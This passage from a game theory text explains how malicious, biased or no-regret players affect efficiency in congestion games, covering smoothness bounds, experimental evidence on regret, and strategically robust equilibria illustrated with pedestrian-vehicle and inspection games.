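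Malicious drivers can also make traffic faster. The reason is related to Dietrich Braess's 1968 paradox, in which closing a road speeds up everyone's journey. *On Information Controls* (2026) gives the standard example. One unit of traffic goes from A to D, through either B or C. The roads from A to B and from C to D each have a delay equal to the share of drivers using them, and the other two roads always have a delay of 1. Half the drivers go each way, and everyone's journey takes 1.5.

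Now suppose a link with no delay opens from B to C. A driver can then use both of the roads whose delay depends on traffic. Neither can take longer than 1, so this route is never worse than the alternatives. Everyone uses it, both roads fill up, and the journey takes 2. Closing the link would bring it back to 1.5. *D3C* (2020) cites a real example, New York's 2009 closure of Broadway near Times Square, which was meant to reduce congestion.

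### When malicious drivers speed up traffic

Unlike Braess's network, a larger one built by Babaioff and colleagues benefits from malicious drivers. In the version below, 100 drivers travel from Start to Finish, and x is the number of drivers on a road.

| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to U, V to Finish | 0.3x |
| U to M, N to V | 0.6x |
| U to N, M to V | 0 |
| M to N | Any fixed time |
| Start to V, U to Finish | 60 |

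When everyone is rational, all 100 drivers go from Start to U, through the middle to V, and on to Finish. Half go through M and half through N. Each journey takes 30 + 30 + 30 = 90 minutes. A driver who bypassed the middle on one of the 60-minute roads would also take 90 minutes.

Then six drivers turn malicious. They go from Start through U, M, N and V to Finish. This route uses all four roads whose delay depends on traffic, so no other route does more harm, whatever the other drivers do. If the other 94 keep to their routes, the roads from U to M and from N to V carry 53 drivers each instead of 50, and the rational drivers' journeys take 91.8 minutes.

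But a bypass still takes only 90 minutes, so some rational drivers switch. In the new equilibrium, two go from Start straight to V, two go from U straight to Finish, and the other 90 stay in the middle.

| | Drivers on Start–U and on V–Finish | Drivers on U–M and on N–V | Rational drivers' journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody malicious | 100 | 50 | 90 minutes |
| Six malicious, before adjustment | 100 | 53 | 91.8 minutes |
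| Six malicious, after adjustment | 98 | 51 | 89.4 minutes |

A driver who goes through the middle adds traffic to both outer roads, from Start to U and from V to Finish, while a driver who uses a bypass adds to only one. By making the middle slightly worse, the malicious drivers push others onto routes that cause less congestion, and the rational drivers save 0.6 minutes each. Their journey time falls by 2/3 percent when 6 percent of the traffic is malicious, so the price of malice is −1/9.

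The saving grows faster if delays depend more steeply on traffic. Measure traffic so that the total is 1, and time so that a bypass takes 1. Let the delay be D₁(x) = xᵈ/2 on the outer roads and D₂(x) = (2x)ᵈ/2 on the two congestible roads in the middle. If y is the traffic on each outer road, including a malicious share ε, then each of the middle roads carries y − 1/2 + ε/2. Drivers are indifferent between the middle and a bypass when

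D₁(y) + D₂(y − 1/2 + ε/2) = 1.

At ε = 0, y is 1 and the slopes of D₁ and D₂ are d/2 and d. Differentiating gives (d/2)y′ + d(y′ + 1/2) = 0, so y′ = −1/3. The journey takes 1 + D₁(y), which falls at a rate of d/6. Dividing by the original journey time of 3/2 gives a price of malice of −d/9.

Babaioff and colleagues contrast this with Braess's paradox. Tim Roughgarden showed in 2001 that the harm from Braess's paradox has a limit that depends only on the size of the network, whereas −d/9 has no limit even in a network of fixed size. But Roughgarden's limit applies to a ratio of total delays, while −d/9 is a rate for the first few malicious drivers. However steep the delays are, the rational drivers' journey in this network cannot fall below 1, because their routes take as long as a bypass plus an outer road. Malice can therefore shorten their journey by at most a third, from 1.5 to 1.

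An operator who could close roads would do much better in any case. If nobody could drive through the middle, 50 drivers would use each bypass, and every journey would take 15 + 60 = 75 minutes.

### Whether play settles down

Congestion games with only rational drivers always have a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. Adding a malicious player can leave the game without one. Babaioff and colleagues give an example with two roads, each with a delay equal to the square of its traffic. Rational drivers make up one unit of traffic, and a single malicious player controls another unit.

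The malicious player wants to send its traffic where the rational drivers are, and they want to avoid it. Because delay rises more and more steeply as traffic increases, the malicious player does the most harm by sending all its traffic down one road. The rational drivers would then all use the other road, and the malicious player would want to switch, so no fixed choice is stable, as in matching pennies.

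The game does have an equilibrium in which the rational drivers divide equally and the malicious player chooses a road by coin toss. Half the rational drivers then have a delay of 1.5² = 2.25 and half have a delay of 0.5² = 0.25, which averages 1.25. If both units of traffic were rational, every driver's delay would be 1. Babaioff and colleagues proved that an equilibrium in which only the malicious player randomises exists whenever delays change continuously with traffic. If delays rise in a straight line or level off as traffic increases, there is also a pure equilibrium.

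The coin toss requires coordination. If many small malicious drivers each tossed their own coin, about half would take each road, and the delay would be close to 1. So one attacker who controls many machines can do more damage than the same number of independent attackers with one machine each.

### When anyone might be malicious

Gairing (2008), in *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games*, studied a finite number of players, each malicious with some probability. Players know this probability but not which of the others are malicious. Pure equilibria may fail to exist even when delays rise linearly, and deciding whether a given game has one is NP-complete. If all players choose among the same identical roads and are equally likely to be malicious, there is a simple test: a pure equilibrium exists only if that probability is at most 1/2 and the number of roads either is two or divides the number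 of players. For example, a game with four players and three roads has no pure equilibrium, however small the probability of malice.

Gairing uses the ratio definition of the price of malice and finds that it grows in proportion to the expected number of malicious players, Δ. When delays are straight-line functions and all players are equally likely to be malicious, the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to the lowest possible cost is between Δ + 2 and Δ + (3 + √(5 + 4Δ))/2. If Δ is 5, this ratio is between 7 and 9. Without malicious players it is 2.5, so the price of malice is between 2.8 and 3.6.

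A small chance of malice can also reduce the delay in the worst equilibrium by a factor of up to 2.5. In Gairing's example, each of three players chooses between a route with two links and a route with three. Each player has a delay of 2 if all use the short routes and 5 if all use the long ones. The second case is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would still have a delay of 5. Malicious players use every link, which slows the long routes more than the short ones, so a player on a long route would then gain by switching. If each player is malicious with a probability of 1 percent, the only equilibrium has a delay of 2.04.

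The improvement is fragile because it depends on that exact tie. With a 1 percent chance of malice, a player who leaves the long route while the others stay gains only 0.03. Players who overlook such a small gain would stay on the long route, much like the committee members who ignored a small bonus for voting yes.

### Malice against a central planner

In *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games*, Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan (2009) replaced the selfish drivers with a planner who minimises their total delay, while a malicious player controls a share α of the traffic. They divided the total delay of the planner's share by the total delay that share would have if the planner controlled all the traffic. They called this ratio the "cost of malice" to avoid adding a third definition of the price of malice.

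In the earlier example, 100 drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 100 minutes and a narrow one that takes one minute for each driver on it. The best split is 50 drivers on each road, for an average trip of 75 minutes. If 20 drivers are malicious, they all take the narrow road. The planner's best response is to send 40 of the other 80 drivers there too, which gives those 80 an average trip of 80 minutes. The cost of malice is 80/75, or about 1.07.

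Selfish drivers would have done the same as the malicious ones, since the narrow road takes only 60 minutes. Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that, on parallel roads with linear delays, a malicious player can do no more harm than selfish drivers would. In these networks, the cost of malice is at most 1 + α/2, and a pure equilibrium always exists. But if the network has an extra route that passes through all the roads, the cost of malice can grow in proportion to the number of roads.

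*Selfish or Malicious* (Abdallah, Woods and Cason, 2026) models defenders of connected computer systems. Some defenders misjudge the probability of an attack, and some are malicious insiders. An equilibrium still exists, but inefficiency grows exponentially with the security budget.

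## Welfare guarantees that do not need equilibrium play

The price of anarchy and the price of malice assume that the rational players reach an equilibrium. They may not reach one if it is too hard to find or if they keep reacting to each other. Roughgarden noticed that many proofs of price-of-anarchy bounds use the equilibrium assumption only once and in a weak form, so the same bounds hold for players who satisfy a much looser condition.

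### The smoothness argument

Let Cᵢ(s) be player i's cost when the players use the strategies in s, and let C(s) be the total. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes s and s\*,

Σ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s).

Each term on the left is what player i would pay after switching alone from their part of s to their part of s\*. Now let s be an equilibrium and s\* the outcome with the lowest total cost. If μ is less than 1, the proof takes three lines:

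- C(s) = Σ Cᵢ(s), by the definition of total cost;
- Σ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), because no player can gain by switching alone;
- Σ Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s), because the game is smooth.

Together these give C(s) ≤ λC(s\*) + μC(s). Moving μC(s) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives

C(s) ≤ [λ / (1 − μ)] C(s\*).

Only the second line depends on how the players behave, and it compares each player's strategy with a single alternative, s\*ᵢ. It only has to hold for the sum over players, so one player may do worse than they would by playing s\*ᵢ if others do sufficiently better.

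### Routing with affine delays

In atomic routing, a finite number of drivers each choose a route. Suppose every road has an affine delay, meaning that it takes ax + b minutes when x drivers use it, where a and b are not negative. Consider a road with z drivers in s and y drivers in s\*. If one of those y drivers switched to their route in s\*, the road would have at most z + 1 drivers. The road therefore adds at most y[a(z + 1) + b] to the left side of the smoothness condition. For whole numbers that are not negative,

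y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Therefore, y[a(z + 1) + b] is at most 5/3 of the road's total delay in s\* plus 1/3 of its total delay in s. Summing over all roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the total delay in the worst equilibrium is at most (5/3) / (2/3) = 2.5 times the optimal total delay.

Some games reach this limit. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, give a family of examples that includes this one, in which each road takes one minute per driver:

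| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| 2 | A2, B2 | A1, A3, B3 |
| 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three take their long routes, each A road has two drivers and each B road has one, so every trip takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes. A driver who alone switched to the short route would still spend 3 + 2 = 5 minutes, so nobody gains by switching. If all three took their short routes, every trip would take 2 minutes.

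The short route is never slower than the long one, and it is faster unless both other drivers always take their long routes. This bad equilibrium therefore relies on weakly dominated strategies and is not trembling-hand perfect. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that drivers who gradually shift towards better routes move away from it, and that the other standard worst-case examples are also unstable. So the figure of 2.5 is probably too pessimistic for drivers who learn this way.

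### Players who only avoid regret

A player's regret over T rounds is their average cost minus the average cost of the best single strategy they could have used in every round, given what the others did. Play is no-regret if every player's regret falls to zero or below as T grows. Players can keep changing strategies forever and still satisfy this condition.

The strategy s\*ᵢ is one of the fixed strategies in the comparison, so a no-regret player does at least as well as s\*ᵢ on average in the long run. The smoothness condition covers every outcome, equilibrium or not, so it holds in every round. Averaging the three lines of the proof over all rounds gives the same bound, λ/(1 − μ), plus an error that goes to zero as regret does. Roughgarden calls this an extension theorem.

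Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, had already proved the 2.5 bound for no-regret players in affine congestion games. Their "price of total anarchy" compares average welfare under no-regret play with the optimum. It can grow much faster than the price of anarchy. For example, when jobs choose among n identical machines and the social cost is the load on the busiest machine, it grows at least in proportion to √n.

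In one of Roughgarden's examples, no-regret play differs from equilibrium. Four players each choose one of six machines, numbered 0 to 5, and each player's loss is the number of players on their machine, including themselves. In a pure equilibrium they all choose different machines, and each has a loss of 1. Suppose instead that they use only the even machines in half of the rounds and only the odd ones in the rest, with two players on one machine and one on each of the other two. If they rotate through all such arrangements, each has an average loss of 1.5. Always choosing the same machine would also have given an average loss of 1.5, so nobody has any regret, although in every round someone could have reduced their loss by 1 by moving to an empty machine.

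Some players who learn from experience still have regret. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two identical roads that take one minute per driver, and each day everyone takes the road that was faster the day before. Every trip takes 100 minutes, while a driver who stuck to one road would have averaged 50.5 minutes. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves that standard learning methods can produce swings like this if players react too strongly to delays. Everyone's trip then takes twice as long as with an even split, or 16 times as long if delays rise with the fourth power of traffic.

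Players can avoid regret with simple methods such as Hedge, which makes a strategy exponentially less likely to be chosen as its past costs add up. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, showed that players who use Hedge quickly get close to the smoothness bound. For ten drivers with ten routes each and delays scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their result guarantees an average total cost over T rounds of at most 2.70 times the optimum plus about 747/T. The last term falls below 0.1 after about 7,500 rounds, which would take about two hours in online auctions held once a second and about thirty years for drivers who commute once per working day.

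### Players who are close to a best response

The proof also works for players who settle for a nearly optimal strategy. Suppose each player's cost is at most 1 + ε times what it would be after any switch. (Here ε is a proportion, unlike the fixed amount in the earlier definition of ε-equilibrium.) The second line of the proof gains a factor of 1 + ε, so

C(s) ≤ (1 + ε)[λC(s\*) + μC(s)],

which rearranges to

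C(s) ≤ [(1 + ε)λ / (1 − μ(1 + ε))] C(s\*).

If each driver's route may take up to a fraction ε longer than the best alternative, the worst-case travel time in affine routing is 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) times the optimum. (Roughgarden's text prints the numerator as 5 − 5ε, but the theorem gives 5 + 5ε.) At ε = 0.1 the ratio is 5.5/1.9, or about 2.9, which is about 16 percent more than the 2.5 at ε = 0. The three drivers reach the 2.9 ratio if each B road takes 7/12 of a minute per driver instead of a full minute. Their long routes then take 4.58 minutes, 10 percent more than the 4.17 they could get by switching, while the optimum is 1.58.

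The bound stops existing when μ(1 + ε) reaches 1, because the right side of the inequality then contains at least as much of C(s) as the left. With μ = 1/3 this happens at ε = 2, when players may pay three times what they need to. But Christodoulou and colleagues showed that other values of λ and μ also work for affine routing, such as 19/7 and 1/7, and they found the best pair for each ε:

| ε | Bound with λ = 5/3, μ = 1/3 | Best possible bound |
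|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | 25 | 10.6 |
| 2 | None | 14.3 |

A finite bound therefore exists for every ε, and it grows roughly as (1 + ε)(3 + ε).

### When some players are arbitrary

An arbitrary player may do far worse than s\*ᵢ, so the second line of the proof fails. We can still apply it to the rational players alone. Let C_R be their total cost and C_A the arbitrary players' total cost. The smoothness condition then gives C_R ≤ λC(s\*) + μ(C_R + C_A), which for affine routing becomes

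C_R ≤ 2.5C(s\*) + 0.5C_A.

This is little help, because arbitrary players can make costs as high as they like. Suppose ten rational drivers each have their own road, which takes one minute for every driver on it. Five arbitrary drivers could use a separate road that takes no time, but they drive through all ten of the others instead. Each rational driver's trip now takes 6 minutes instead of 1. The rational drivers have no other route, so they are still best-responding, yet their total travel time is six times the optimum.

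Blum and colleagues still proved guarantees for two kinds of game. In the first, k souvenir sellers each choose a place to set up every day, and n tourists buy from the first seller they come across. A seller with no regret averages at least about n/(2k − 2) sales per day, whatever the others do. With 5 sellers and 800 tourists, this is 100 sales, while an equal share would be 160.

The proof is based on what a seller would get by copying a rival's location. Without her, the other k − 1 sellers would average n/(k − 1) sales. If she copied the location of one of them at random, she would get at least half of that on average. Blum and colleagues extend this to copying a random rival's location from a random day, and conclude that some fixed location would have brought her at least n/(2k − 2) sales per day on average. A seller with no regret does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for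 each no-regret seller individually.

Their other result is for "valid games", which have three properties:

- extra activity adds less to welfare the more there already is;
- each player earns at least what their presence adds to welfare;
- the players' earnings add up to no more than welfare.

For example, suppose internet providers choose which cities to serve, and the providers in each city share its value equally. Welfare is the total value of the cities served. If extra players can never lower welfare, average welfare is at least half of the highest welfare the no-regret players could achieve on their own, no matter how many players with arbitrary behavior join them.

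To see why, suppose the no-regret players added their optimal strategies to what everyone is already doing. Welfare would then be at least their optimum. This would raise welfare by at most the sum of what each of them would earn by switching alone to their optimal strategy. On average they already earn at least that sum, and their earnings cannot exceed welfare. The optimum is therefore at most twice average welfare.

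This guarantee covers total welfare, including the arbitrary players' earnings, but does not protect the no-regret players' own payoffs. If one provider serves a city worth 12 and five arbitrary providers move in, welfare is still 12, but the first provider's earnings fall from 12 to 2. Blum and colleagues state their 2.5 bound for congestion games only when every player avoids regret, and they note that in some games arbitrary players can make welfare arbitrarily bad.

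In congestion games, the shape of the network can limit how much non-rational drivers harm rational ones. *Playing the Wrong Game* (Meir and Parkes, 2014) studies traffic in which each driver is too small to affect delays. Let k be the largest number of separate routes that a single other route can cut across. However the other drivers behave, the rational drivers' delay in equilibrium is at most what it would be if everyone were rational and there were k times as much traffic. With affine delays, this is at most 4k/3 times the optimal average delay. If k is 1, as with two parallel roads, the rational drivers are never worse off than if everyone were rational, so the price of malice cannot be positive.

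### Biased drivers

We can say more if we know how drivers are biased. Meir and Parkes define the "biased price of anarchy" as the total true delay when drivers are in equilibrium according to the delays they perceive, divided by the lowest possible total true delay. In one of their examples, a pessimistic driver acts as though every road had α times its actual traffic. The table gives the worst-case ratio for affine delays when every driver has the same α, and the ratio for the earlier example, in which 100 drivers choose between a road that always takes 100 minutes and one that takes a minute per driver.

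| α | Worst case | Two-road example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 5.26 | 1.27 |

Moderate pessimism helps because it discourages drivers from using congested roads. When α is 2, a driver perceives a delay of 2ax + b instead of ax + b. The extra ax equals the delay the driver imposes on everyone else on the road, so the bias works like a perfect toll.

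Extreme pessimism does serious harm. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes, and another takes 6 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. Drivers with an α of 20 think the second road would take 120 minutes if everyone used it, so half of them take the slow road. The average trip takes 31.5 minutes instead of 6. In similar examples with larger α, the harm has no upper limit, even though the true and perceived delays are both affine.

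It is therefore not enough for the true game and the perceived game each to be smooth. Meir and Parkes use a condition that links a road's true delay c to its perceived delay ĉ. For any two amounts of traffic x and x′,

xc(x) + (x′ − x)ĉ(x) ≤ λx′c(x′) + μxc(x).

In a biased equilibrium, no other traffic pattern has a lower total delay when each road's perceived delay is held fixed, so the terms (x′ − x)ĉ(x) sum to at least zero over all roads. Summing the condition over all roads then gives the bound λ/(1 − μ) again. *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games* (2016) improves the resulting bounds for one class of biases.

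Meir and Parkes give two kinds of bound for drivers with different biases. One depends on the average bias but gets worse as k increases. The other doesn't depend on the shape of the network but does depend on the worst bias. If drivers misjudge affine delays by up to 10 percent in either direction, total delay is at most 1.63 times the optimum when they all make the same error, and at most 2.99 times the optimum under the second kind of bound when their errors differ. Meir and Parkes leave open whether a similar analysis works for mixed biases in atomic games.

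### Whether people avoid regret

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2017) measured regret in an experiment where 120 people, in groups of five, bid for advertising positions. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and participants could change their bids at any time. The five positions attracted clicks from 2, 11, 20, 29 and 38 percent of users. Each participant was randomly assigned a value per click of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins.

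Half of the groups used a payment rule under which bidding one's true value is always a best response, and the other half used the rule common in real advertising auctions. Some participants knew their value from the start, while others had to work it out from their earnings.

Bids never settled down, and participants changed them more often as time went on, but regret fell. In the second half, participants earned on average 10 to 20 percent less than they would have with the best fixed bid, depending on the version of the experiment. This loss was less than 6 percent for participants with the highest value and more than 50 percent for those with the lowest. The correlation between value and regret was −0.68.

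Participants with low values bid too much, perhaps because they were frustrated at always getting the worst positions. Values were assigned at random, so differences in education or ability cannot explain the gap. The gap is less pronounced in coins than in percentages, because these participants had little to lose. If everyone had bid truthfully under the first payment rule, the lowest-value participant would have earned 0.42 coins per auction and the highest-value participant 6.3. The smoothness bound depends on the participants' total regret, so a large percentage loss on a small amount weakens it only slightly.

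The auctions reached about 90 to 95 percent of the highest possible welfare, but this is a weak test of the theory. With these values and click rates, assigning the positions at random would achieve 86 percent on average, and even the worst assignment would achieve 72 percent. Typical guarantees for auctions are much lower, such as Roughgarden's 50 percent for simultaneous second-price auctions.

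That guarantee also assumes that nobody bids more than the goods are worth to them, but the low-value participants did. Suppose an object is worth 10 to one bidder and 1 to another, and the second bids 11 while the first bids 0. The second bidder wins for free, and the first would have to pay 11 to win, so neither has any regret, even though welfare is only a tenth of what it could be.

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) also provides evidence from real traffic, using sensors to track the journeys of nearly 16,000 students in Singapore. It compared each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood at about the same time, for the same school, by the same means of transport. Excluding the fastest students, the average difference was about 6 minutes and the median 4 minutes 40 seconds, while the average trip took about 29 minutes. By this measure,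 a typical trip took roughly a quarter longer than necessary. The true figure could be higher, because faster routes may exist that none of the students used.

For many small drivers with affine delays, Christodoulou and colleagues bound the inefficiency at 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε). This is about 1.8 when ε is 0.25, compared with 1.33 for exact equilibrium. The actual inefficiency seems to be much lower. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) uses data from the same project to estimate an empirical price of anarchy of 1.11 to 1.22.

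### What a good ratio can hide

A worst-case ratio can hold even when welfare falls sharply. Suppose ten drivers are split evenly between two identical roads, where a trip takes one minute for each driver on the road, and then all end up on the same road. Every trip now takes 10 minutes instead of 5, so total delay doubles but stays within 2.5 times the optimum. The earlier criticism from *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* also applies here, since a driver who chose a road by coin toss would spend at most 5.5 minutes on average, whatever the others did.

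The ratio can also change even when the players' choices do not. If every route took each of the three drivers 100 minutes longer, the ratio of the bad equilibrium to the optimum would fall from 2.5 to 105/102, or about 1.03, though each driver's trip would still take 3 minutes longer than at the optimum. If each B road instead took 0.9 minutes less, the ratio would rise to 4.1/1.1, or about 3.7. The bound of 2.5 does not apply in this case because its proof requires b to be at least zero, and here b is −0.9, even though every delay on a road in use is positive.

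The price of anarchy can be near 1 even when traffic is terrible. Suppose 1,000 drivers instead of 100 choose between the 100-minute road and the road that takes a minute per driver. Everyone spends 100 minutes in equilibrium and the best possible average is 97.5 minutes, so the price of anarchy is only 1.03. But a driver alone on the roads would need one minute. Monnot and colleagues therefore propose comparing actual travel times with those on empty roads, and they estimate this ratio at 1.34 for the students in Singapore.

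## Strategies that guard against other players' deviations

A bound on total welfare does not guarantee any one player a good payoff, so a player who depends on unreliable people may prefer a strategy that protects their own payoff whatever the others do. The most cautious choice is a security strategy, which has the highest guaranteed payoff. That payoff is the player's security level. In the stag hunt, hunting hare guarantees 3 and hunting stag guarantees nothing, so hare is the security strategy and the security level is 3.

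### Why equilibrium play is safe in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and every equilibrium strategy is also a security strategy. Suppose the first player averages v in equilibrium. The second player cannot gain by switching strategies, so no switch can lower the first player's average below v. By keeping the equilibrium strategy, the first player therefore averages at least v against any opponent, including one who makes mistakes or plays at random.

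In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who chooses each option a third of the time averages 0 against everyone. This is safe, but it doesn't profit from an opponent's errors, such as always playing rock. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023) studies players who accept a limited risk to profit from such errors. It calls a strategy ε-safe if its worst-case average payoff is within ε of the game's value, v. For example, a player who shifts 10 percentage points from scissors to paper earns an average of 0.2 per round against someone who always plays rock, and loses at most 0.1 per round on average against anyone else.

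The guarantee fails in other games because opponents may hurt a player even when this also hurts themselves. In the lopsided matching pennies game with a top payoff of 320, the row player's equilibrium strategy is to choose Top half the time, which averages 75 if the column player also plays the equilibrium strategy. If the column player always chose Right, it would average only 60. The row player's security strategy, choosing Top one time in eight, averages 75 whatever the column player does.

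*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world is positive-sum?* (2026) explains that a player's equilibrium payoff equals their security level if the opponent's equilibrium strategy is also the one that would hurt that player most. For example, the column player chooses Left 12.5 percent of the time, which limits the row player's payoff to 75, even though the column player isn't trying to do harm.

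*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (July 2026) proves that the same thing happens in some congestion games. In the earlier game with four players and six machines, a player's cost is the number of players on their machine, including themselves. If everyone chooses a machine uniformly at random, which is an equilibrium, each player's average cost is 1 + 3 × 1/6 = 1.5. A player who chooses this way would still average 1.5 even if the other three conspired to harm them. The theorem covers any number of players and any number of identical machines. When costs rise faster than the number of players on a machine, it assumes that the hostile players randomise independently.

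### Allowing for nearby behaviour

A security strategy prepares for everything, while a Nash strategy prepares only for the equilibrium itself. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, propose a compromise. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each player chooses the strategy with the best worst-case payoff over a set of behaviours close to what the others actually do. In symbols, every player i's strategy pᵢ must maximise

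min uᵢ(pᵢ, q), over all q within a distance ε of p₋ᵢ,

where p₋ᵢ stands for the others' strategies. Here ε measures how far the others might stray, not an amount of payoff. With ε = 0 this is Nash equilibrium. When ε is large enough to include all possible behaviour, every player uses a security strategy.

The distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of earth into a new shape with the least work. We can think of a mixed strategy as earth spread over the available actions, with more earth on the more likely actions. Changing the strategy means moving earth from one action to another, and the work is the amount moved times the distance between the actions. The distance between two strategies is the least total work needed to turn one into the other.

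The analyst decides how far apart the actions are. For a car, braking gently might be 1 away from keeping the same speed, and stopping 2 away. If the equilibrium strategy is to keep the same speed, a car that brakes gently 10 percent of the time deviates by 0.1, and one that stops 10 percent of the time deviates by 0.2. If any two different actions are 1 apart, this measure is the total variation distance. The nearby behaviours can include actions that nobody uses in equilibrium, and several opponents may deviate together.

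Immune equilibria are rare, but Lanzetti and colleagues proved that strategically robust equilibria exist under the same assumptions as Nash equilibria. They also showed that approximating a strategically robust equilibrium is no harder than approximating a Nash equilibrium, and similar algorithms work for both. Each player must consider infinitely many nearby strategies, but can calculate the worst case by imagining an adversary who may replace the other players' actions and incurs a fixed penalty per unit of distance. With the right penalty, the search becomes a finite problem.

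In the stag hunt, a hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag but allows for a failure rate of up to ε has a worst-case expected payoff of 4(1 − ε) from hunting stag. This is at least the 3 that hare pays as long as ε is at most 0.25, which is also the limit that p-dominance gives. The two approaches give different results for hare. Under p-dominance, hare stops being a best response if the partner hunts stag more than 75 percent of the time. But both hunting hare is strategically robust at every ε, because hare always pays 3 and players in this kind of equilibrium guard against bad outcomes without guarding against missing good ones.

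### The pedestrian and the vehicle

Lanzetti and colleagues' main example is a self-driving vehicle that approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The vehicle can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. If the family waits, the vehicle does best by maintaining its speed and less well by decelerating. Stopping always gives it 0. If the vehicle maintains its speed and the family crosses, the vehicle gets −50 and the family −100. A collision at a lower speed causes much smaller losses.

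The game has three Nash equilibria. In one the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits, in another the vehicle stops and the family crosses, and in the third both randomise. Lanzetti and colleagues set all distances between actions to 1, so ε is the extra probability that the other side does something unexpected.

| ε | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.03 | Maintain, wait; stop, cross; one mixed |
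| 0.03 to 0.11 | Decelerate, wait; stop, cross; one mixed |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Decelerate, wait |
| About 0.66 and above | Stop, wait |

At ε = 0.03, the vehicle allows for a 3 percent chance that the family crosses. The risk of a high-speed collision then lowers its expected payoff by 1.5, which makes decelerating the better choice. At ε = 0.11, the family no longer relies on the vehicle to stop. From about ε = 0.66, the vehicle stops and the family waits, so neither proceeds.

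"Decelerate, wait" is not a Nash equilibrium, because the vehicle would do better to maintain its speed if the family were certain to wait. But decelerating lowers the vehicle's payoff only slightly when families wait, and once 3 percent of them cross, decelerating gives a higher and less variable payoff than maintaining speed. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would decelerate too, which is plausible but remains a conjecture.

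### When caution raises payoffs

Caution usually lowers a player's average payoff when nothing goes wrong. Lanzetti and colleagues found games in which it does the opposite for everyone, an effect they call "coordination via robustification". One is a game between a worker, who can shirk or work, and an employer, who can inspect or not:

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Shirk | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
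| Work | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. A cautious worker allows for more inspections than the employer actually makes, and so is willing to shirk only if inspections are rarer than before. A cautious employer likewise skips inspections only if shirking is rarer. Both probabilities therefore fall to 0.5 − ε, which gives these results:

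| ε | Worker shirks | Employer inspects | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 10% | 10% | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Above 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

Past 0.5, the employer inspects all the time even though the worker never shirks, and loses much of the benefit.

In a free-rider game, two people each gain 1 if at least one of them contributes to a public good, and contributing costs 0.4. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each contributes 60 percent of the time and has an average payoff of 0.6. If ε is 0.2, each contributes 80 percent of the time and has an average payoff of 0.64. But the game also has Nash equilibria in which one person always contributes and gets 0.6, while the other never contributes and gets 1. Once ε exceeds 0.4, the free rider contributes too, which lowers their payoff from 1 to 0.6.

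The routing example has the same limitation. Two drivers use a network with a bridge that causes Braess's paradox, and caution reduces both travel times in the worst equilibrium. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver's trip averages 17 with the bridge and 16.7 without it. But if the drivers take different outer roads, each trip takes only 14, and neither driver wants to switch, whether or not the bridge is open.

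Caution can also benefit the players at someone else's expense. When two firms choose how much to produce and each guards against the other producing ε more, both produce less. In the earlier example, where the price is 12 minus total output, each firm produces 4 − ε/3. Each firm's profit rises from 16 to 18 at ε = 3, then falls back to 16 at ε = 6. But at ε = 3 customers pay 6 per unit instead of 4. Their surplus, which is what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay, falls from 32 to 18. Welfare including customers therefore falls from 64 to 54.

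In *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to large groups in which each player cares only about the total or average of what others do. They simulated 100 electric cars charging overnight at prices that rise with demand. When demand unexpectedly rose for two hours, moderately cautious owners had lower average and worst-case costs than owners in the ordinary equilibrium. In a simpler version, with a fixed evening price and a night price that depended on demand, the price of anarchy fell to 1 at ε = 1.2. Allowing for extra demand discourages owners from crowding into the cheap hours, much as moderate pessimism acted like a toll for drivers. At ε = 4 in the main simulation, owners spread their charging almost evenly and no longer took advantage of the hours when other demand was low.

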